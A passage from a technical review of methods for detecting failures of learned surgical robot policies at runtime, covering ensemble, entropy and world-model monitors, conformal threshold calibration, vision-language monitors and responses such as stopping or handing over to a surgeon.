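The position alarm flagged 19 of 21 failures, with a false alarm rate of 21%. The thresholds set on chicken also worked on beef without adjustment. These are good results for a signal available after a single movement, but an alarm based only on the first movement can't detect anything that goes wrong later.

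With the position alarm, the robot and human together reached the target shape in 38 of 40 trials, compared with 19 for the robot alone. Thompson and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 47.5%, but a person finished all 19 additional trials, and a robot that always called for help could have scored higher. They also report about 79% autonomous operation, but that figure covers only the 19 trials that would have succeeded without help. The robot worked alone in 15 of those, and in 17 of all 40 trials.

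The policy failed in more than half of these trials. If it failed less often in routine use, a larger share of the alarms would be false. For example, if it failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts and the alarm worked equally well, the alarm would flag about 45 failures and raise about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be justified.

In a further test, a person controlled one arm and the policy controlled the other. The position alarm went off in seven of ten trials, though only one needed help. The rotation alarm, which had been less accurate in the earlier trials, made no errors in its ten trials, but only one of them would have failed without help. The best signal and threshold may therefore depend on the task, and finding them for a new task requires enough failed trials.

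### Inserting a needle in a simulator

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used an ensemble of diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until a sequence of movements remains. The team trained the policies on about 100 simulated demonstrations of pushing a needle into a suturing phantom, generated by a program that had the exact positions of the needle and the entry point. At each decision, a monitor took the largest variance in the predicted sequence and tested whether it was unusual compared with familiar runs.

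The team created four kinds of trouble:

- **Dropped needle (12 runs).** In the example shown, the needle fell at step 8 and the monitor reacted at step 30.
- **Badly placed camera (8 runs).** The monitor classed the situation as out-of-distribution through most of the run.
- **Phantom moved before insertion (9 runs).** The uncertainty didn't always rise, because the new position often resembled a starting position in the training data. The policy simply followed the phantom.
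- **Phantom moved after insertion (27 runs).** The uncertainty rose strongly and the monitor reacted at about step 70.

The third result is encouraging, because the monitor mostly left the policy alone when it could cope. But the study doesn't show how often the monitor would work in a single operation. For each kind of trouble, the team combined the runs by taking the highest uncertainty at each step, so one very uncertain run could trigger detection for the whole group. They reported neither a failure detection rate nor a false alarm rate, and they let the policy continue after each detection. (They tested a separate limit on the needle's movement as a second safeguard.)

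The monitor also used a 5% significance level for each decision. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent decisions, about 64% of normal runs would contain at least one false alarm. The real figure would probably be lower because successive decisions resemble one another, but a threshold for a whole operation has to account for the repeated testing.

### Getting the signal from one policy

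Training and running several copies of a large model such as GR00T-H takes a lot of computation. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead proposes creating copies by slightly changing the weights of one trained policy, then measuring how much their movements differ. All copies start from the same random noise, so the differences come from the changed weights rather than from chance.

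*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (2026) instead calculates how well the training demonstrations cover the current embedding. In simulated non-surgical tasks, this performed about as well as a two-policy ensemble and took up to 50 times less computing time. The calculation uses the embeddings of the demonstrations but not their movements, so, like distance from earlier cases, it could miss a dangerous scene that looks familiar.

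A third method uses the randomness of the policy itself. A diffusion policy can generate many different action chunks from one image. Their variance is a poor measure of trouble, because a policy may have learned two good ways around an obstacle. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure action-chunk entropy, which is low when the samples form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. For each future step, they sort the sampled movements into bins. In its basic form, the entropy of one step is

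$$E = -\sum_b q_b \ln q_b$$

where $q_b$ is the share of samples in bin $b$. Adding up the values for all steps gives the score for the chunk.

Suppose five of ten samples go 10 mm to the left and five go 10 mm to the right. The variance is 100 mm², but only two bins contain samples, so the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the ten samples are spread evenly from 9 mm left to 9 mm right, one in each bin, the variance falls to 33 mm² while the entropy rises to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Judged by variance, the first case looks more worrying, even though the policy has two clear options there and none in the second case.

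Römer and colleagues tested the score on five tasks outside surgery, including stacking blocks and folding a rope. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Entropy alone reached 74%. Their complete system, FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the entropy is high and the images also look unfamiliar, reached 78%. It flagged about 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in about 35% of successful runs. A stricter type of threshold lowered these figures to 72% and 16%, but either pair of error rates would be worrying in a robot operating near a bile duct.

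However, low entropy doesn't prove that a situation is familiar. The samples all come from one network, and Empleo and colleagues note that generative models tend to underestimate their uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

### Plans that keep changing

Policies that predict chunks provide another signal, because successive chunks overlap. A policy might predict 16 steps, carry out eight and then predict the next 16. It has then predicted the same eight steps twice, once from the old image and once from the new. If the first prediction goes left around an obstacle and the second goes right, the policy may be about to hit it.

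*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced a measure of this temporal inconsistency as part of a monitor called Sentinel. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes how it works. At each decision the software samples many chunks and compares the distribution of the overlapping steps with the one from the decision before. It adds up the differences:

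$$\eta = \sum_{i} D(P_i, Q_{i+1})$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution predicted at decision $i$, $Q_{i+1}$ is the one predicted for the same steps at the next decision, and $D$ is a statistical distance between them. The method raises an alarm when $\eta$ exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts.

When a real robot pushed a chair under a table, temporal inconsistency flagged eight of ten failed attempts and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. The variance of the policy's outputs flagged six, also with one false alarm. But in simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, such as steadily drifting off course, temporal inconsistency detected only 44% of failures. Agia therefore combines it with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing.

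In tests by Römer and colleagues, temporal inconsistency had a balanced accuracy of 68%, lower than entropy overall but higher on the chair task. They note that temporal inconsistency tends to rise when a policy settles on one of several good options, because the prediction then changes from two groups to one. They also found that summing the score over a whole rollout detects many failures late, largely because failed rollouts last longer.

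*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related signal to decide how much of a chunk a surgical robot should carry out. The software generates two chunks from almost identical random noise. The robot stops following the chunk at the first step where the two differ too much or the difference suddenly jumps, though it always completes a minimum number of steps. It then takes new images and plans again. In one trial, it carried out about 24 steps per chunk while lifting tissue and 17 while cutting.

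On a soft phantom, complete successes out of 20 trials rose from 11 to 12 for handling a needle and from 11 to 16 for cutting out a piece of tissue. Some of the gain probably came just from using shorter chunks, because in a separate comparison on the cutting task the robot succeeded four times in ten with the longest chunks, six with the best fixed length and seven with the adaptive length. Su and colleagues say that the signal mixes missing data with the unpredictability of soft tissue. This matters less when the robot responds only by taking another image, which can help in both cases.

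### Agreement on the wrong movement

All the networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same demonstrations and can inherit the same mistake. Suppose that all five networks have learned to go left, and that in the next patient the tube to cut is on the right. If $p^*$ is the correct movement, the average squared error of the ensemble has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i - p^*\rVert^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) + \lVert \hat p - p^*\rVert^2$$

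In the earlier example the proposals were 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 mm to the left. If the correct movement is 10 mm to the right, the average squared error is 400.4 mm², but the monitor can calculate only the 0.4 mm² that comes from the spread of the proposals. Calculating the other 400 mm² requires the correct movement, which the robot does not have.

Training each network on a different random selection of the demonstrations makes the networks more varied, but no selection will include an arrangement that none of the recordings contain. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) used such an ensemble to score the behaviour of other policies during training. For one type of policy, the variance often stayed below its threshold, so nearly every state received the same favourable score. In the tissue trials by Thompson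 and colleagues, one failure triggered neither the position alarm nor the rotation alarm.

The opposite error occurs when several movements are correct. Empleo and colleagues describe demonstrations that pass an obstacle on either side, or that start far apart and meet at the needle's entry point. Networks trained on them may disagree at the start even though every proposed movement would work. The robot carries out the average of these proposals, which could lead straight into the obstacle, as could averaging retrieved demonstrations. Entropy handles two distinct paths well, but it is high when good demonstrations vary continuously, as they might when a surgeon can grasp a broad sheet of tissue almost anywhere.

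### Commands that the instrument does not carry out

All these signals come from the movements a policy proposes, so none directly measures what the instrument does. The cables in many surgical instruments cause hysteresis, meaning the tip's position depends partly on the direction it came from. If five networks agree on a movement of 10 mm but the tip moves only 7 mm, the variance between their proposals is the same as if it had moved the full distance. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives this mismatch as one reason signals based only on actions can miss failures.

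The next image may reveal the shortfall, but only if it changes the proposed movements enough to make the networks disagree. When the simulated needle fell, the ensemble took 22 steps to react, and Empleo and colleagues suggest this was because the gripper or the phantom mostly hid the needle. A more direct check compares the command with the movement the camera then records.

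## Detecting trouble from what the camera sees

A camera can record a failure that leaves the policy's proposed movements unchanged, such as a needle slipping in the gripper. Some monitors measure how unusual each image is, while others measure whether the picture changes as it normally would after the commanded movement. Researchers can build both kinds from successful attempts alone and then limit false alarms with a method called conformal calibration. In the main surgical test, by Huang and colleagues, a monitor called FoMo-FD detected almost all failures using images from a camera on the instrument, but fewer than half using images from a fixed camera.

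### Scoring single images

Random network distillation measures novelty with two networks that receive the same image. The target network, $g$, has random weights that never change, so it converts each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. The predictor, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce those numbers on images from successful rollouts. The novelty score of an image $o_t$ is the distance between the two outputs:

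$$s(o_t) = \lVert f_\theta(o_t) - g(o_t) \rVert$$

On a familiar image, the target might output (3, −1) and the predictor (2.9, −1.1), which gives a score of 0.14. The predictor was not trained on unfamiliar images, so for one of those the outputs might be (−2, 6) and (1, 2), which gives a score of 5.

Römer and colleagues use this as the image score in FIPER, alongside their entropy score for movements. The two networks work on the policy's embedding rather than raw pixels, so a change that the policy ignores should have little effect. FIPER also adds up the scores from the last few steps. When the team based alarms on a single moment instead, most of the successful rollouts triggered a false alarm. On its own, the image score reached a balanced accuracy of 67% across the five non-surgical tasks, but only 55% on one of them, pushing a T-shaped block, where guessing would give 50%.

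A likelihood score comes from a model of how probable each observation is. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced one, logpZO, in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Their network learns to turn random noise into observations like those in successful demonstrations. Running it backwards turns a new observation into noise, and the further the noise is from zero, the more unusual the observation. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step in one simulated task, versus 1.45 seconds for temporal inconsistency.

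However, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that models that estimate likelihood sometimes rate abnormal data as highly probable, partly because they learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows. A model that had mostly learned the texture of wet liver could rate an image of scissors around the wrong duct as normal.

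*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detecting novelty in single images, and part of it covers gallbladder surgery. The familiar images are smoke-free frames from six operations at one hospital. The unfamiliar ones range from smoky frames of the same operations, to gallbladder removals with other instruments, to cataract surgery. The team tested 24 methods on these images and two other kinds of medical image, and found that results from everyday photographs did not carry over to medical ones. Not every change in the benchmark is a reason for a robot to stop. Smoke appears whenever a surgeon seals tissue with electric current, so a robot that stopped for all smoke would stop in most operations.

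### When every image looks normal

Some failures don't produce an unusual image. If the camera freezes, each frame is a copy of an ordinary one, so a monitor that scores frames separately can't detect the fault, even though the instrument should have moved and still appears in the same place. Similarly, a needle may turn slightly in the gripper from one frame to the next, and each position may resemble one in the demonstrations.

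Detecting these failures requires a model of normal change, usually called a world model, which predicts later images from earlier ones and the robot's movements. Ward and colleagues trained one on successful rollouts and used its uncertainty about the next image as the alarm score. On a two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre, its failure detection rate was 3.8% better than the next-best learned method's. But the score measures only how uncertain the prediction is, so it can be low even when the actual image is quite different from the predicted one.

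### How FoMo-FD computes its score

FoMo-FD, short for Flow-Matching World Model for Failure Detection, scores each incoming image. The image first passes through DINOv2, a general vision network used without modification. DINOv2 divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and computes a list of features for each patch. A smaller network compresses each list to eight numbers, so 2,048 numbers describe the whole image.

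The world model receives the last four compressed images and the next four commanded movements, which together form the context $c$. It learns from these what the compressed image normally looks like four steps later. The real robot took about ten steps a second, so the whole window covers 0.8 seconds.

Usually several outcomes are normal, because tissue never gives way in exactly the same manner twice. The model therefore learns a whole distribution, using a technique called flow matching. For each training example, the computer takes the compressed image $x_1$ that really followed and some random noise $x_0$, and mixes them:

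$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the real image. The direction from noise to image is $x_1 - x_0$, and the network $F$ learns to output this direction from the mixture and the context:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x_\tau, \tau, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$$

After training, following these directions from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$ turns noise into a normal outcome. FoMo-FD goes the other way. It starts with the compressed image $z_t$ that the camera has just delivered and solves

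$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = F(x, \tau, c), \qquad x(1) = z_t$$

backwards to $\tau = 0$. The nonconformity score, a number that grows as an observation departs from normal execution, is the squared length of the result:

$$r_t = \lVert x(0) \rVert^2$$

The backward path should end in ordinary noise near zero if the new image is a normal outcome of the recent images and commands, and tends to end farther from zero if it isn't.

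An example with a single number shows what this adds. Suppose that the number is how far the instrument tip moves in the picture after a command of 10 mm, and that in successful rollouts it follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The backward path then ends at $(z_t - m)/s$, and the score is

$$r_t = \left(\frac{z_t - m}{s}\right)^2$$

If the tip normally moves 10 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a movement of 7 mm scores 9. In a step where the standard deviation is 3 mm, the same movement scores 1. The plain prediction error would be 3 mm in both cases. Using the model's uncertainty as the score would rank the more worrying case lower, because the uncertainty would be 1 mm in the first case and 3 mm in the second, however far the tip moved.

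### Setting the threshold

The designers still have to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Conformal calibration uses the scores of successful rollouts to set this threshold so that it bounds the false alarm rate.

Let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the highest scores reached in each of $N$ successful rollouts of the policy, and let $s_{N+1}$ be the highest score in a future successful rollout. Assume that all $N+1$ rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. The future rollout then has the same chance of being the lowest of the $N+1$ scores, the highest, or anything in between. Ignoring ties, the chance that it exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score is

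$$P\left(s_{N+1} > s_{(k)}\right) = \frac{N+1-k}{N+1}$$

To keep this at or below a target $\alpha$, the designers choose

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Huang and colleagues used 19 successful rollouts for each task and a target of 5%. This gives $k = 20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peak scores. A new successful rollout has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of exceeding it. With 18 rollouts the chance would be 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so 19 is the smallest number that can meet the target.

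The calculation uses peak scores because the monitor checks every step, and one high score triggers an alarm. The bound therefore covers a whole rollout. It applies to each camera separately, so if either camera can stop the robot, the combined bound is 10%.

The team calibrated the threshold on the policy's own rollouts rather than on demonstrations. Median peak scores were 2% to 8% lower in the rollouts, so a threshold taken from the demonstrations would probably have been too lenient.

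### What the threshold does not bound

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that a laboratory might have recorded. Any one set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. The real false alarm rate exceeds a value $f$ only if all 19 calibration scores happened to fall in the lowest $1 - f$ of the possible scores, which has probability

$$(1-f)^{19}$$

The real rate therefore has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describe this spread with a beta distribution, which becomes narrower as the calibration set grows. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. A laboratory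 that again uses the largest score as its threshold would need 59 successful rollouts to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%.

More seriously, the bound applies only to successful rollouts, so it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that ignored the camera and produced random numbers would also satisfy it. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for missed failures would require recorded failures.

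*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how to limit the share of unsafe situations that pass without a warning to $\epsilon$, using as few as $1/\epsilon$ examples. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives $1/(N+1)$ as the lowest miss rate that $N$ unsafe examples can guarantee, which is about 3.8% for the 25 unsafe flights of a small drone in its experiment. By the same formula, a surgical robot would need 19 recorded failures to hold misses to 5%, and the bound would cover only future failures like those 19. A laboratory could hardly collect that many unforeseen complications, though it can record 19 dropped needles in an afternoon.

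The bound also depends on future rollouts being exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. Ward and colleagues say this may fail if the surroundings or the operator's behaviour change, hardware wears or sensors drift. A new hospital could bring all of these changes at once, along with patients whose tissue looks different.

Xu and colleagues gave a robot that had learned to fold a flat towel a crumpled one with a blue spatula beside it. They also replaced the white or grey towel in the cleaning task with a green one. With thresholds from the familiar setting, most of the monitors did worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful rollout. The researchers suggest that the robot moved more slowly and jerkily in the new setting even when it succeeded. Thresholds from successful rollouts in the new setting worked better, but collecting those rollouts in a hospital would mean completing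 operations with the robot before its monitor had any guarantee there. If scores are generally lower in a new setting, the old threshold will instead miss more failures.

### Seventeen tasks in a row

A bound of 5% per task adds up over an operation. SRT-H's clipping and cutting phase has 17 tasks. If each has a false alarm rate of 5% and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

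$$1 - 0.95^{17} \approx 58\%$$

So more than half of perfectly good operations would stop at least once. To hold the whole sequence to 5%, each task would need a rate of

$$\alpha = 1 - 0.95^{1/17} \approx 0.30\%$$

The smallest rate that $N$ rollouts can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, so each task would need about 331 successful calibration rollouts, or more than 5,600 for all 17 tasks. Even if the alarms aren't independent, 339 per task are enough, because 17 times 1/340 is exactly 5%. The robot would have to make more attempts, since failed ones don't count. In the needle task that Huang and colleagues used, the policy succeeded in only 10 of 20 ordinary attempts.

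Calibrating on whole operations would require fewer recordings. The designers could first use separate recordings to scale each task's scores to make them comparable, and then take the highest scaled score from each complete operation. Nineteen successful operations would bound the false alarm rate at 5% for the whole operation. But the highest of 17 peaks is higher than a typical single peak, so the threshold rises and the monitor misses more failures. Collecting more rollouts for each task has the same drawback, because the largest of 331 scores is usually well above the largest of 19.

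### Four tasks and 20 kinds of failure

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two tasks with a real dVRK, pulling tissue aside and inserting a shunt (a small tube). Each task had its own ACT policy and its own monitor. One camera had a fixed view of the workspace, and another on the instrument's wrist had a close view of the tip.

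The test set contained 80 successful rollouts and 320 failed ones, covering 20 kinds of failure. A failure counted as detected only if the score exceeded the threshold after the failure began. The team adapted several existing monitors to the same tasks. It calibrated them on the same rollouts, except for the vision-language model, which gave yes-or-no answers. The two movement-based monitors use policies that receive images from both cameras, so each has one result.

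| Monitor | Wrist camera: failures detected | Wrist camera: false alarms | Fixed camera: failures detected | Fixed camera: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0% |
| FoMo-FD without the commanded movements | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| Same world model, prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| Same world model, uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
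| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| Vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% | 20.3% | 12.5% |

| Movement-based monitor (both cameras) | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 29.4% | 0% |

From the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 306 of the 320 failures and raised two false alarms in 80 successful rollouts. The same world model detected only 4.1% of failures when Huang and colleagues used its uncertainty as the score instead. That result is only indirect evidence about Ward and colleagues' method, because their network predicts its uncertainty directly, while Huang and colleagues measured the spread of 16 sampled predictions.

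The main model also benefited slightly from chance. Over four training runs with different random starts, detection averaged 93.4% and the false alarm rate averaged 4.7%, close to the 5% target.

The table shows what each signal responds to in some of the failures. It gives the number of detections out of 20 rollouts, or out of 10 for the frozen camera.

| Failure | FoMo-FD, wrist | FoMo-FD, fixed | logpZO, wrist | Ensemble disagreement |
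|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blood over the images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Needle starts in an unfamiliar place | 20 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Needle slips in the gripper | 20 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Instrument doesn't follow commands accurately | 20 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Insecure grasp of the needle | 18 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Ring misaligned with the post | 13 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Frozen camera | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

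Blood over the lens makes each image unusual, so logpZO detects it without any information about time. It misses most cases of a slipping needle or a frozen camera. Without the commanded movements, FoMo-FD detected only two of the ten frozen cameras, presumably because a still image suggests a fault only when the instrument should be moving. Huang and colleagues note that a simple dedicated check could detect a frozen camera just as well.

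When FoMo-FD detected a failure from the wrist camera, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. On the real robot, the averages ranged from 0.07 seconds for tissue lost from the grasper to 1.70 seconds for a frozen camera. The slowest case overall, a needle in an unfamiliar starting place, took 3.44 seconds. The team measured these delays by replaying recordings, so the monitor has not yet stopped a robot. Whether a second is soon enough depends on what the instrument is doing to the tissue.

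### Natural and induced failures

Only 90 of the 320 failures came from the policy's own mistakes. The researchers induced the other 230, for example by forcing the gripper open, altering how far the instrument moved for each command, or drawing blood droplets on the images. FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of the natural ones with the wrist camera, but only 56.5% and 20.0% with the fixed camera.

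The difference makes sense because an induced fault often begins abruptly, while a policy that drifts slightly off target barely changes the picture. Misalignments made up much of the shortfall, with FoMo-FD detecting 13 of 20 rings that missed the post and eight of ten misaligned shunts. These are also the failures most like a clip placed slightly off target, so 87.8% is probably the better estimate of what this monitor would catch when a policy operates by itself, though that average depends on how many examples of each failure the team included.

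The mix of failures also affected the comparison with ensembles. Ensemble disagreement flagged 48 of the 90 natural failures (53%) but only 55 of the 230 induced ones (24%). Among the induced failures, it flagged 21 of the 30 in which the researchers forced the gripper open, three of the 40 with artificial blood, and none of the 50 in which the needle or ring slipped or the camera froze. The overall figure of 32.2% therefore understates how well ensembles detect the policy's own mistakes, although FoMo-FD did clearly better on those too.

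All the tissue was synthetic or simulated, and one operator recorded every demonstration, which probably made normal execution look more uniform than it would in patients. If several surgeons had recorded the demonstrations on tissue that bled and moved with breathing, successful rollouts would have varied more. Their higher peak scores would have raised the threshold, and more failures could have stayed below it. Huang and colleagues say that ex vivo or in vivo use would need larger and more varied recordings, and that longer tasks such as suturing may need information about the task phase or a longer memory.

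### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model might recognise failures from descriptions of them, without learning what normal execution looks like. The team gave one, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the task, descriptions of possible failures and one video frame per second. Using the wrist camera, it raised an alarm in 17.8% of failed rollouts and 16.2% of successful ones, a balanced accuracy of about 51%. It detected some obvious events, such as nine of ten cases in which someone moved the shunt, but it also raised false alarms in 13 of the 20 successful rollouts of the ring task.

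The model in the surgical test was small and had no training for the task. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts at tasks ranging from kitchen chores to assembly, drawn from 14 public sources. The models judged each attempt after it had finished, which is easier than monitoring it live. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. The six general models included Qwen versions with two, four and eight billion parameters, but not a larger relative of the surgical test's model. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general ones.

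Accuracy depended mainly on what the models had to see. They did well when an object had clearly moved to the right or wrong place, but none exceeded 60% when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. They also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. A great deal in surgery depends on contact, including whether a clip has closed around the whole duct. A monitor that assumes success when in doubt also risks missing failures, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms. Newer models may do better.

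Lack of surgical training data is a further problem. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) used medical vision-language models to detect unfamiliar images. None of their models had been trained on surgical data, so they left out OpenMIBOOD's surgical images, saying the predictions would be unreliable.

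For now, these models seem better suited to questions that don't need a fast answer, such as whether the task is progressing. Agia uses one this way, alongside a faster statistical check.

### The view through an endoscope

FoMo-FD's best results come from a wrist camera, which surgical robots don't normally have. SRT-H's wrist cameras were too bulky for use in patients. Robots that operate on patients use an endoscope, which shows the workspace from some distance, much like the fixed camera. The fixed camera's detection rate of 46.2% may therefore be more relevant to current hardware.

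Even that figure depends heavily on the task. The fixed camera detected all 40 failures when the robot pulled tissue aside, which changes a large part of the picture. It detected 52 of 120 in the needle task and 33 of 120 in the ring task, where a failure shows in only a few millimetres of metal at the instrument's tip. FoMo-FD shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves little of that detail in a wide view.

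The fixed-camera results were also erratic. FoMo-FD detected none of the 20 insecure needle grasps with the commanded movements included, but 14 without them. Versions with longer windows or less training data did better from this camera than the main version. The team compared them on the test rollouts, so this result would have to be confirmed on new ones.

Combining signals helped somewhat. FoMo-FD can miss a situation that was abnormal from the start, because it compares each new image with the ones just before it, which were also abnormal. An image score like logpZO doesn't have this weakness. Letting either monitor raise the alarm increased detection from the fixed camera to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the successful rollouts. Cropping the image around the instrument tip might also help. In FailBench, cropping to the region that decides the outcome improved the best model by 2.4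 percentage points, but nobody has reported trying this with FoMo-FD.

An endoscope also moves, unlike the fixed camera. When the surgeon or the robot repositions it, the whole picture changes for reasons unrelated to the instrument commands. The world model would probably score an ordinary change of view as a failure unless it also receives the camera's movements and has trained on recordings that include them.

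## What the robot can do once an alarm is raised

An alarm helps only if the robot then does something safer than carrying on. It can hold still, withdraw, try again, ask a person for instructions, or hand over control to the surgeon. The right choice depends on what the instruments are doing, and stopping can sometimes injure the patient. The robot also needs limits on its movement that always apply, because an alarm may come late or not at all.

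### Why stopping is not always safe

Holding still works less well in surgery than in a factory, because the patient's breathing keeps moving the liver and a cut vessel keeps bleeding. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), the robot stops if the force on it exceeds a threshold, which works well because the bolt stays where it is until a person takes over.

The table covers three moments in a gallbladder removal. Its entries are inferred from what the instruments are doing, not from tests on a robot.

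| Moment | If the robot holds still | If it withdraws | Probably safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clip is half closed around a duct | The clip neither seals the duct nor releases it, and each breath pulls the duct against the jaws | The jaws drag the duct with them, or a loose clip falls into the abdomen | Open the jaws if the clip still allows it, then back away |
| A grasper is pulling the gallbladder, with open scissors nearby | The tension changes with each breath and may tear the tissue | The tissue springs back when the grasper lets go, perhaps onto the scissors | Withdraw the scissors first, then ease the tension slowly |
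| A vessel is bleeding | Blood continues to flow and hides the vessel | If a grasper was squeezing the vessel, letting go makes the bleeding worse | Keep any grip that slows the bleeding, use suction and call the surgeon |

Fully closing the clip would be best if it were on the correct duct, but the alarm may have gone off because it is on the wrong one. A nonconformity score is a single number, so it can't distinguish between these cases. The robot has other information that doesn't depend on interpreting an image, such as how far each pair of jaws has closed and which task it was performing. Engineers could use this to write a separate stopping routine for each of the 17 clipping and cutting tasks, but they would have to foresee what each routine needs to handle.

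A robot could, for example, continue suction while the surgeon takes over. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robotic assistants, describes a dVRK system that significantly reduced the surgeon's workload by detecting blood and suctioning it away.

### Trying again, asking, or handing over

Retrying makes sense after a missed grasp, because the tissue is still intact and the gripper can open. It makes less sense when the policy has no relevant training data, because the network may respond to a similar image with a similar movement. A robot could retry once after a missed grasp but not after an alarm near a duct.

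The robot can ask a person to make the decision and still carry out the task itself. Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up! The Precautionary Principle and the HOT-Bot Framework*, give the example of a robot that finds an unexpected tumour during an operation. It could remove the tumour, report it or ignore it, and they ask whether an uncertain robot would freeze or make the choice alone. They want developers to give the robot a way to tell the surgeon when it is uncertain what to do. Asking works if the patient is stable while the robot waits, so it suits a tumour better than a bleeding artery.

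Either the surgeon or the robot can start a handover. Thompson and colleagues point out that a surgeon who has to decide when to intervene must watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. If the robot starts the handover, as theirs did when pulling tissue, the surgeon can watch less closely but depends on the monitor. FoMo-FD missed more than half of the failures when it used a fixed camera, so if the monitor had a similar view, the surgeon would still need to be able to take control without a prompt from the robot.

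Nagy and Haidegger warn in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* that an unwanted handover to the surgeon could also be dangerous, because the surgeon may have lost track of the operation while the robot was working.

### How far an instrument travels

In tests on recordings, FoMo-FD with the wrist camera raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. An instrument moving at speed $v$ travels $v \times 0.98$ in that time. The table also shows how far it would go if it kept moving for another 2.7 seconds, a typical time for a person to take control in the driving studies below.

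| Instrument speed | Distance before the alarm | Distance if it moves until a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 2.0 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 5 mm/s | 4.9 mm | 18 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 9.8 mm | 37 mm |
| 20 mm/s | 19.6 mm | 74 mm |

At 10 mm/s, the instrument could cross from one tube to its neighbour before the alarm. In the kind of failure that took longest to detect, 3.44 seconds, it would travel 34 mm. Stopping at the alarm prevents the extra distance in the last column, but the patient still waits about 3.7 seconds after the failure starts before someone has control.

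### How long a person needs to take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, found that mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds.

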